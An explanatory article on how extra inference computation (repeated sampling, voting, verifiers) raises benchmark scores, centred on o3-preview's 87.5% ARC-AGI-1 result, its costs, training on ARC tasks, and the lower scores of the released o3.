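# High-compute test results: o3 on ARC-AGI, the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad golds, and what such scores measure

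## Weights, samples and selection rules: how extra computation raises a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a system's score is usually the share it solves. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the score depends on both the model and how much computation the testers use on each problem. Several of the best-known results came from runs that used far more computation per problem than any product did at the time. In December 2024 a preview version of o3, a model from the US company OpenAI, reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for secondary-school students. People disagree about what such scores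 describe, and much of the disagreement is about the steps between a model and its submitted answer.

### Weights and configurations

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large collection of numbers that stay fixed during an ordinary test. Running them on a problem to get an answer is called inference. The inference configuration is everything that determines how that run goes: how long the model may reason, how many complete attempts (samples) it makes, which prompts and tools it gets, and the selection rule a program uses to turn several samples into one submitted answer.

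People always use a model in some configuration, so "the released model" means the model together with the settings that the public could use on a given date, in comparing test results with products. A company can sell a model's weights but report a score from a configuration that it does not sell. It can also report a score for weights that it never releases.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, shows how much the configuration can change the score of a single model. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74% (11.1 correct answers) with one sample per problem. The average rose to 83% (12.5) when OpenAI drew 64 samples per problem and took the consensus answer, and to 93% (13.9) when it drew 1,000 and ranked them with a learned scoring function. The post's opening claim that o1 places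 among the top 500 students in the country is based on the 93% score, but the opening doesn't mention the configuration that produced it.

### Longer reasoning and more samples

Testers can use extra computation within a single sample. A reasoning model such as o1 writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A longer chain leaves room to check steps and replace a failing approach. This computation is sequential, so each part of the text can build on what came before. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy on the AIME rising with thinking time, plotted on a logarithmic axis, which means that each further gain requires multiplying the computation used. A longer chain also takes more time to produce, because the model generates its text one piece at a time.

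The other way is to draw more samples. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same weights will usually produce two different attempts if given the same problem twice. A tester with enough machines can run hundreds of attempts at once. This parallel computation multiplies the computing used but adds much less to the waiting time. Parallel thinking is the common name for running several lines of reasoning on one problem at once and then combining them or choosing among them.

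When a tester both draws more samples and makes each one longer, the increases in computation multiply. A thousand samples of 50,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) come to 50 million tokens for a single problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the two methods can overlap in practice, since a system may generate many candidates, choose a few, and then refine those at length.

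### What many attempts are worth

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take p = 0.1 and k = 32. Then 0.9^32 is about 0.034, and pass@32 is about 97%. A model that fails nine times out of ten on this problem will almost certainly produce a correct solution somewhere among 32 attempts. Much smaller probabilities also become respectable if k is large enough:

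| Success rate on one attempt (p) | pass@32 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 64% |

The formula applies to a single problem, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose half the problems on a test have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. The average success rate is about 5%, for which the formula predicts that 32 samples will cover about 81% of the test. They actually cover about 50%, because most of the hard problems remain unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but a small group of problems with tiny success rates can make the benchmark average improve much more slowly, along a power law. More samples don't help on problems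 where p is exactly zero.

Testers have to estimate p from a finite number of attempts, which brings in a small trap. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives consistently low results. The usual remedy is to draw a larger pool of N samples, count the c correct ones, and ask how likely it is that k samples taken from the pool would miss all of them:

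pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With 10 correct samples in a pool of 100, this estimate of pass@32 is 98.3%, compared with 96.6% from the plain formula.

### Picking the answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled solutions is correct. Computing it requires an answer key, which is not available to a user with a new problem or a contestant who may submit only one solution. In the example with p = 0.1, about three of 32 samples are correct, so submitting one at random succeeds 10% of the time, the same as generating a single sample. The selection rule determines whether the usable score is near 10% or near the pass@32 score of 97%.

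OpenAI's o1 post reports how much selection raised a score on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems and a limit of 50 submissions per problem. A model further trained from o1 generated many candidate programs for each problem. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average. Submitting 50 chosen by their results on public tests, tests the model wrote itself and a learned scoring function scored 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions and did no selection of its own, the score was 362.14, above the gold-medal threshold. With that many submissions, the contest's grader does the selecting, so the score is close to a pass@k.

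The simplest selection rule that works without a key is a majority vote. Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 42, and a model reaches 42 in 30 of 100 samples. The other 70 samples are wrong in different ways. Twelve end in 40, eleven in 44 and ten in 36, and the remaining 37 spread over a dozen other numbers with at most five each. The commonest answer is 42, so the vote returns the right result although the model is wrong 70% of the time. ("Majority" is the customary word, but a plurality is enough.)

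Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to agree in their final answer more often than faulty ones do. They drew 40 samples per question from each of four language models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single attempt and 74.4% with the vote. The weakest model gained much less, rising from 4.1% to 7.3%.

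Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If 35 of the 100 samples make the same mistake and answer 40, then 40 wins, and drawing more samples makes that wrong result more certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also uses the 30% case, describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples and flattening after about 40 samples. The steady rise can hold only for problems where the correct answer is already the most common. Stroebl and colleagues list harm on hard tasks among the known limits of voting. A problem with p = 0.1 can have a pass@32 of 97% even though the correct answer loses the vote nearly every time.

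Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or coloured grids, which can be checked cell by cell. It doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, leaving no identical answers to count. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but said it might extend to open text given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

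Proofs therefore need a method that assesses each candidate. In the mathematical cases this is a verifier, a model call that checks a candidate solution without seeing the official answer. A system can use the verifier's judgements to reject candidates one by one, or it can rank N samples and submit the top one, which is called best-of-N. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) contrasts best-of-N, which relies on a model to score each response, with voting, which relies only on how often an answer appears and is therefore attractive where scoring takes a lot of computation or is unreliable. Verifiers also make mistakes, and one that sometimes accepts wrong solutions limits how accurate the whole procedure can be.

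Reports sometimes confuse these measures. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a commentary published the day o3 was announced, at first used the pass@ notation for what its author took to be majority votes over many samples, then corrected it. The error matters because the same 1,024 samples can give very different scores under the two measures.

### A measurement from 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early large experiment on the gap between generating a correct sample and identifying it. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of that period, which are weak by later standards, and measured coverage and precision separately. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct sample, which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. Precision is how often one can identify the correct samples among those generated.

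When a program can check answers automatically, higher coverage directly raises the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that a model must repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o (29.62% against 24%) and cost less ($10.80 in total against $39). These figures depend on the tests that came with each software project, and Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the faults those tests gave inconsistent results on the same code.

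Brown and colleagues had no such checker for mathematics word problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried to pick the answer without the key, by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same hundredfold increase in samples, the best improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. All of them levelled off at around 100 samples, or several hundred according to the paper's abstract. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer that the selection rules did not return.

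Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct samples were lucky guesses, with nothing in them that a better selection rule could use. They read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set, and judged over 90% of them logically sound.

Later work suggests that the plateau came more from the selection methods than from repeated sampling itself. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model directly check its own randomly drawn samples, and scores kept improving as they scaled this up. The procedure raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, on popular benchmarks. The absolute scores from both studies are now out of date, but the distinction between coverage and precision applies to any model.

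### The two tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell holds one of ten values (usually drawn as colours), and the test taker has two attempts per test input. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

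The number of attempts the rules allow is separate from the number of samples a system draws. A system may draw a thousand samples for one puzzle and submit only two grids, such as the two most frequent.

ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, lists four sets of tasks on its page *ARC-AGI-1*: 400 training, 400 public evaluation, 100 semi-private and 100 private. The private set is for competitions in which entries run without internet access. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. Those tasks are unpublished, but sending them to outside companies creates some risk of a leak. Scores on the public and hidden sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports evidence that the public evaluation tasks are easier than the private ones, though the organisation had meant them to be equally hard.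 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 21% on the public evaluation tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones.

The configuration affected scores on this benchmark even before o3. With direct prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of small programs per task and keeping those that reproduced the task's example pairs, which served as a partial answer key. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like this would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that one can no longer assign a score to an approach without specifying a compute budget. When ARC Prize announced the o3 results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it required performance reports to include a measure of efficiency,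 such as cost.

The IMO was designed as a contest for people, not as a benchmark. According to the IMO, contestants face three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per day. Each of the six problems is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete proof, but partial progress can earn some points. About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve, and the score needed for it depends on how that year's contestants perform.

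Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants work independently with only writing and drawing instruments, and may not use books, calculators or computers. Team leaders and official coordinators agree on whole-number marks under a common marking scheme. The rules limit a human contestant's effort quite tightly, to four and a half hours of one person's thinking in each session. A laboratory can keep to the same two sessions exactly and still run any number of samples in parallel, so the rules limit a machine's effort much less.

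### Three readings of a high-compute score

A score from a high-compute run on either test can be read in three ways. It may describe the released model, in which case members of the public could expect about the same performance from the product. It may describe a separate, expensive system made up of the weights, samples, selection rule and budget used in that run. Or it may describe what a set of weights can achieve under some procedure, whether or not anyone offers that procedure to the public.

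## The December 2024 test of o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the 87.5% score together on 20 December 2024. The model was o3-preview, an early version that differs from the o3 OpenAI released four months later. ARC Prize tested it on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, using two settings that OpenAI specified, six and 1,024 samples per task. ARC Prize now reports the results as follows.

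| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given | $1,900 |

The scores include fractions because some tasks have more than one test input, as Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024).

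Even the lower semi-private score was far above those of OpenAI's earlier models. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o1 at 35% in its strongest setting, which used about 22,000 tokens per task, and Interconnects repeats a figure of about 50% for o1 pro, a more expensive product. François Chollet, who wrote the announcement for ARC Prize, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said he did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

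The comparison with o1 mixes two changes, since o3-preview had new weights and made six attempts at each task. The table gives no single-attempt score, so it is hard to say how much of the increase from 35% to 75.7% o3-preview would have achieved with one attempt.

### Where the extra computation went

Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives the average length of one attempt. On the semi-private set:

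6 samples: 33.5 million / (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens

1,024 samples: 5.7 billion / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens

The attempts were equally long, on average, in both settings. ARC Prize reports that the high-compute setting used 172 times as much computation, which closely matches the increase in samples from 6 to 1,024, a factor of about 171. The rise from 75.7% to 87.5% therefore came from making more attempts and using some rule to pick from the larger pool, rather than from longer reasoning in each attempt.

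The time per task rose only about tenfold, which is consistent with attempts running in parallel. ARC Prize doesn't explain how it measured the times. To finish one continuous 56,000-token text in 1.3 minutes, a large model would have to write about 700 tokens per second, which seems very fast. The column may show the total running time divided by the number of tasks.

The public rows break this pattern. Dividing tokens by samples gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the six-sample setting and about 23,000 in the 1,024-sample setting. Easier tasks could explain why the first figure is below 56,000, but not why attempts at the same 400 tasks would be half as long in the larger run. At 46,000 tokens each, 1,024 samples per task would total about 19 billion tokens, but the table lists 9.5 billion. Perhaps many tasks got fewer than 1,024 samples, or the total omits some. ARC Prize doesn't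 explain the difference, so the public rows are a poor guide to what 1,024 samples cost or achieve.

The results show which puzzles the model failed. It solved 366 of 400 tasks, or 91.5%. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found that success fell as the grids got larger. Models before o3 struggled once a task's example grids held more than about 512 cells in total, and he put o3's threshold at perhaps 4,096. Most tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that can handle that size can suddenly solve a large part of the benchmark. People's success rates did not depend on grid size. He concluded that the benchmark may overstate how much o3 had improved.

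Bober-Irizar tested this idea on o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, by duplicating every row and column of 39 puzzles that the model had solved on the first try. It solved only eight of the enlarged versions, although the rules were the same. The model read and wrote each grid as a sequence of digits, which makes columns hard to track in a large grid.

### The undisclosed selection rule

The system had to reduce 1,024 samples to the two grids per test input that the rules allow. OpenAI never disclosed how the system chose them, and ARC Prize did not describe a method in its accounts of the test. ARC Prize released the prompt, the attempts and the results from the 1,024-sample testing, and invited outsiders to analyse them.

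Greenblatt's earlier GPT-4o entry was described more fully. Redwood Research, where he worked, published the procedure, which was to draw about 5,000 programs per task, choose the 12 most promising, draw about 3,000 attempts to repair them, and take a majority vote among the programs that reproduced the task's examples. Readers can test these steps separately to see how much of the score came from GPT-4o and how much from the selection.

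Outsiders could only guess how o3-preview worked. In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model is a store of small programs learned from human text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one of these programs and applies it, which works for familiar problems but fails on a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, because solving it requires combining known pieces into a new program. Chollet proposed that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which acts as a program in plain language, while a second model evaluates them. He compared the search to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising branches. His hypothesis would explain why a task can use tens of millions of tokens, since the search has to explore an enormous number of paths and often backtrack.

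Chollet also named two weaknesses of such a system. First, only another model can judge its chains of thought, and that model may judge badly on unfamiliar problems, whereas ordinary code can be checked by running it on a puzzle's examples. Second, the system would depend on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, offered a simpler reading. He started from ARC Prize's price chart, which put the larger setting at roughly $5,000 per task. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, that buys about 80 million tokens per answer, far more than a model could write as one text, and he thought this was why people suspected a hidden search. Divided among 1,024 samples, however, the total comes to about 78,000 tokens each, which is plausible for a single chain of thought. (The published token counts bring this down to 56,000.)

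Lambert thought that o3 was probably the same kind of model as o1, with more training and a larger underlying model, and that the sample count was the number of votes in a consensus. He saw no evidence beyond hearsay for a tree search. He noted that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice problems. Mitchell also understood the samples as independent runs of one prompt, with the most frequent answer chosen, but she was not sure whether Chollet or Lambert was right about the search.

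The token counts support Lambert's reading of the gap between the two settings. Plain repetition would produce samples of the same average length in both, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a search that expanded with the budget. The counts don't show what happens inside one 56,000-token sample, and they fit a vote and a verifier that ranks the finished samples equally well. In January 2025 ARC Prize labelled the method "search + sampling", meaning that the system explored individual reasoning steps in parallel and also sampled whole chains, but said it had to speculate because o1 and o3 were closed. The best indirect evidence for a vote is o3's rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, which OpenAI gave in the same announcement. According to Interconnects, that rating came from a consensus over an undisclosed number of samples.

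Bober-Irizar observed that in several of the public tasks o3-preview failed, it seemed to have found the rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. These failures are harder to explain if a simple vote chose the answers, because a vote over hundreds of samples should remove most such slips. Perhaps correct versions of the largest grids were too rare to win, or many samples contained the same slip.

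The meaning of the 87.5% score depends on which account is correct. A customer with access to the model could draw 1,024 samples and count the answers without OpenAI's help. If a separate evaluator chose the grids, the score also depended on a component that customers might not have.

### One run at three prices

OpenAI did not sell access to o3-preview, so the model has no price of its own. ARC Prize estimates the cost by multiplying the token counts by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has twice changed which model it uses.

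| Price list | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 from the token count; $20,000 as published |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's results table at first gave no cost for the larger setting because OpenAI had not yet decided on pricing. The $3,400 figure comes from ARC Prize's January 2025 analysis. Two months later, ARC Prize switched to using o1-pro's price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's successor, follows this change and gives $200 per task for the smaller setting and $20,000 for the larger. These two figures are inconsistent, because they differ by a factor of 100 while the token counts differ by a factor of 170. If 335,000 tokens cost $200, the larger setting's 57 million tokens would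 cost about $34,000.

The reported cost of the run went from $20 per task to $200 and then to $26 during that year, although the 100 puzzles and the answers to them stayed the same.

ARC Prize appears not to have updated one row of the current table for the latest change. The row lists the six-sample public run at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, which is about $600 per million, the o1-pro price. That total is ten times the $6,677 that ARC Prize originally published for the same run. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task instead of $167. The listed cost per public task is more than six times that of a semi-private task in the same setting, even though the public task used fewer tokens.

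None of the prices is obviously the correct one to use. If o3-preview was a larger model than o1, as Lambert suspected, o1's price is too low. The o1-pro price may count the sampling twice. Lambert cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro runs several responses in parallel and returns the most common answer. If its higher price per token covers those extra responses, multiplying it by a token total that already includes all six samples charges for them again. The same would apply to o3-pro's price if that product works similarly.

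ARC Prize nevertheless requires a cost or similar figure with every score, and even before o3 it had argued for comparing efficiency. In September 2024, it pointed out that any brute-force search produces a curve like o1's, with accuracy rising as computation grows exponentially, and that such a search could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without any AI. In its o3 announcement, ARC Prize gave both total cost and cost per task as a first approximation to efficiency, and said the industry would have to work out which measure is best.

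ARC Prize's current policy is to use public retail prices and disregard what a provider spends internally. Its later reports state the score and the cost per task together. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, gives the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24% at $0.20 per task. Anyone can check retail prices, but a company can change them without changing the computation. Token and sample counts stay fixed when prices change, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

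### The $10,000 limit and the cost of further tasks

ARC Prize limited what entrants to its public leaderboard could spend from the start, reasoning that anyone with a data centre could solve the benchmark by brute force if computation were free. The original rule, which Interconnects quotes, allowed $10,000 in running costs for all 500 public and semi-private tasks.

Whether the 75.7% score qualified under that rule depends on which model's prices are used. At o1 prices, the two six-sample runs cost about $8,700, and ARC Prize put the result in first place. The same runs would have cost about $87,000 at o1-pro prices and about $11,600 at o3-pro prices, both over the limit. The current policy applies the $10,000 cap only to a single semi-private run, and the $2,680 for that run is within it.

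The 1,024-sample setting far exceeded the cost limit, whichever prices are used. Its semi-private run alone cost $342,000 at o1 prices and is listed at $456,000 in the current table. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a rule that would exclude a result like the 87.5% score.

The current prices also show what the additional samples bought. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, equivalent to about 12 of the 100 tasks:

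($456,000 − $2,680) / 11.8 ≈ $38,400 per further task solved

In the six-sample run, each solved task cost about $35 on average. Each additional task solved in the high-compute run cost about 1,100 times as much, a ratio that is the same at any price per token, and took about 480 million tokens. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle. On the public set, the score rose by 8.7 points, or about 35 tasks. Each of those tasks cost roughly $21,600 if both rows use the $80 price, but that estimate depends on the unexplained token count.

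The figure is high partly because the system drew 1,024 samples for every task, including the many that six samples were enough to solve. A cheaper procedure might draw more samples only where the first few disagree. Some of the gain may also have come early, but ARC Prize reports results only for six and 1,024 samples, so its table doesn't show how many of the 12 tasks 50 or 200 samples would have solved. If most of them would have been solved by then, the $38,400 went mainly to samples drawn long after the score had levelled off.

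### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 tasks) and shared no further details. ARC Prize therefore labelled the model "tuned". ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) later described the training material as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would include tasks from the test sets, but the original statement specifies only the training set.

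The benchmark's rules permit this. ARC Prize publishes the training tasks so that developers can learn the kinds of concepts the puzzles involve, and the winning competition systems of 2024 also trained on altered copies of them. Mitchell found this disappointing in the competition entries because, for her, much of the benchmark's appeal was that a solver should need only basic notions such as objects, shapes and symmetry, and hardly any practice on such puzzles. A model trained on 300 tasks has had a chance to learn the format and the kinds of rules that Chollet tended to write. If o1 had no comparable practice, its 35% score is a less fair baseline.

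Testing the same model without the ARC tasks in its training would directly measure their effect on its scores. ARC Prize said in its December 2024 announcement that it had not yet done so, and Mitchell also raised the question of how such a model would perform. The released o3, which ARC Prize tested in April 2025, can't answer that question because it differed in other ways and had less computation available, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Training on ARC tasks could have raised both semi-private scores, but it doesn't by itself explain the gap between them, because ARC Prize tested the same model at both compute settings.

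Another concern is that test tasks may have leaked. The solutions to the public evaluation tasks are on the internet, and ARC Prize had already sent the semi-private tasks to OpenAI's servers to test earlier models. ARC Prize now requires providers to agree not to retain data, and it compares public with semi-private scores to look for memorisation. o3-preview's public scores were higher by 7.1 points with six samples and by 4.0 points with 1,024. ARC Prize's current policy for community submissions accepts a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, since the public tasks are easier. An older competition program, icecuber, had scored 39% on the public tasks and only 17% on the semi-private ones. The small difference for o3-preview makes it unlikely that the model had heavily memorised only the public tasks, but a model that had seen both sets could also show a small difference.

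### How much 100 tasks can show

Mitchell considered 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions. Sampling error can be roughly estimated by treating each task as an independent draw from a large supply of similar puzzles. The standard error of a score p on n tasks, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is then √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 4.3 percentage points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score. If the two settings had used different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the scores would be √(4.3² + 3.3²), or about 5.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 22 points.

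Both settings were in fact tested on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more informative. It depends on how many tasks each setting solved that the other missed. Suppose the 1,024-sample run solved 12 tasks that the other missed and lost none. If the settings were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tests. If the larger run gained 18 tasks and lost six, the figure would be about once in 44. We can't tell from the published totals which case is closer to what happened. The larger run could lose some tasks because answers are chosen by vote, and a wrong answer that is outvoted among six samples may win among 1,024.

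The public set, which has more tasks, supports the same conclusion. Its 8.7-point gain is about 3.7 standard errors even without allowing for the shared tasks, although nobody has explained how much computation produced it. Drawing more samples almost certainly raised the score. On new puzzles of the same kind, the increase could plausibly be half of 11.8 points, or well above 11.8.

The evidence that o3-preview passed 85%, the score ARC Prize had set for its grand prize, is weaker. Its score of 87.5% is less than one standard error above that threshold. OpenAI could not have claimed the prize in any case, because the rules require open-source code and a run on the private set. According to Chollet, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then reach 81% on that set.

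## The released o3 and later models on the same test

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, four months after it announced the 87.5% score. ARC Prize tested the public version on the same semi-private set within a week. Customers could choose a low, medium or high reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works before it answers. o3 scored 41% at low and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for o3-preview. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor that ARC Prize introduced that March, o3 scored under 3% at both settings.

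The 53% score may slightly understate o3's ability, because at the medium setting o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still more than 15 points below o3-preview's lower score. The 53% score was nevertheless a clear improvement on o1's 35%.

ARC Prize had a full result for the high setting by June 2025. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* also includes a score for o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3 that OpenAI had started selling by then.

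| Model | Configuration | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview | 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 | high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro | high | 59.3% | $4.16 |
| o3 | medium | 53% | not given |
| o3 | low | 41% | not given |

The best score from a public version of o3 was therefore 14.9 points below o3-preview's lower score and 26.7 points below its higher one.

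### Five differences from o3-preview

ARC Prize listed five differences between the two versions, based mainly on what OpenAI had told it.

The first is the model itself. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* also reports that it had a different architecture and was smaller. ARC Prize's list mentions neither point. ARC Prize wrote in a post on X, quoted by the news site BusinessGhana, that all released "compute tiers" of o3 were smaller than the version it had tested. This could mean less computation per problem rather than fewer weights, so the evidence for a smaller model is weaker than the evidence for a different one.

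The released o3 also accepts images, while o3-preview worked only with text. This gave it no direct advantage on this test, because the testers supply the grids as rows of digits. Using images would probably have lowered its score. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. At the medium setting, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text but only 5.6% as images, which rose to 29.2% when it could also run Python code. Training a model to handle images might affect its reasoning about text, but nobody has published a measurement of that for o3.

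The third difference is computation. OpenAI indicated that the product did not have as much available as o3-preview had, so users should not expect the same results.

ARC Prize now prices o3-preview's tokens at o3-pro's rate, so the ratio of the two models' costs is roughly the ratio of their billed tokens. The six-sample run of o3-preview, priced at $26 per task, used about six times as many tokens as o3-pro at its high setting. The 1,024-sample run, priced at $4,560 per task, used about 1,100 times as many. If o3-pro runs several attempts in parallel and bills for only some of their tokens, the true ratios of tokens generated are smaller.

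OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, but said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI data. ARC Prize thought the released model had probably had some indirect exposure, since the public tasks and discussions of them are on the internet.

Finally, OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a livestream that the production version was more optimised for real-world use and speed than the one shown in December, according to BusinessGhana. A model tuned for speed may stop reasoning earlier, so this difference overlaps with the difference in computation.

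### Why the drop cannot be divided among them

Beger and colleagues mention the gap between the two versions in a footnote and write that the reasons for it "are not known". All five differences are plausible causes. With each change either made or not made, there are 32 possible combinations, but ARC Prize tested only the version with none of the changes and the version with all five, each at several levels of computation.

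Testing a third combination wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because the causes can interact. Suppose four of the differences are grouped together as "the model" and the fifth is computation. The two scores in bold below are real and the other two are invented:

| | Computation in the product | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 65% | **87.5%** |
| Released o3 | **60.8%** | 70% |

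Reducing computation first lowers the score by 22.5 points, and changing the model then lowers it by another 4.2. Changing the model first lowers the score by 17.5 points, and reducing computation then lowers it by another 9.2. Both calculations are correct, but the share of the drop due to computation depends on the order because, in this example, extra samples help o3-preview more than the released o3. Averaging the two orders would give a single figure, but it would still require all four scores.

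The evidence is mixed on whether more computation explains the gap between o3-high and the six-sample o3-preview. Moving the released o3 from its low to its high setting raised the score by almost 20 points, more than the 14.9 points that separate o3-high from o3-preview, so computation could plausibly explain the whole gap. But o3-pro cost eight times as much per task as o3-high and did no better, which is evidence against this. That comparison is weak, because the standard error of a 60% score on 100 tasks is about 4.9 points, so chance could hide a real advantage of several points for o3-pro.

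Some direct evidence also suggests that repeated attempts would help. Beger and colleagues later ran the released o3 three times on 48 ConceptARC test inputs, at the medium setting and with text. On average, 74.3% of its grids were correct. The three answers were all right or all wrong for 39 of the inputs, and mixed for the other nine. These figures imply that o3 found the correct grid at least once for 39 to 41 inputs, a pass@3 of 81% to 85%. A selection rule would have to pick out those correct grids without the answer key, and the gain on ARC-AGI-1 could be quite different because its puzzles are harder.

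Four kinds of run would separate the causes:

- Drawing six and 1,024 samples per task from the released o3, with a majority vote, would measure what the extra samples are worth with the new weights.
- Running o3-preview once per task would show how much of its score it owed to sampling.
- Testing a version of o3-preview trained without the ARC tasks would measure the effect of that training.
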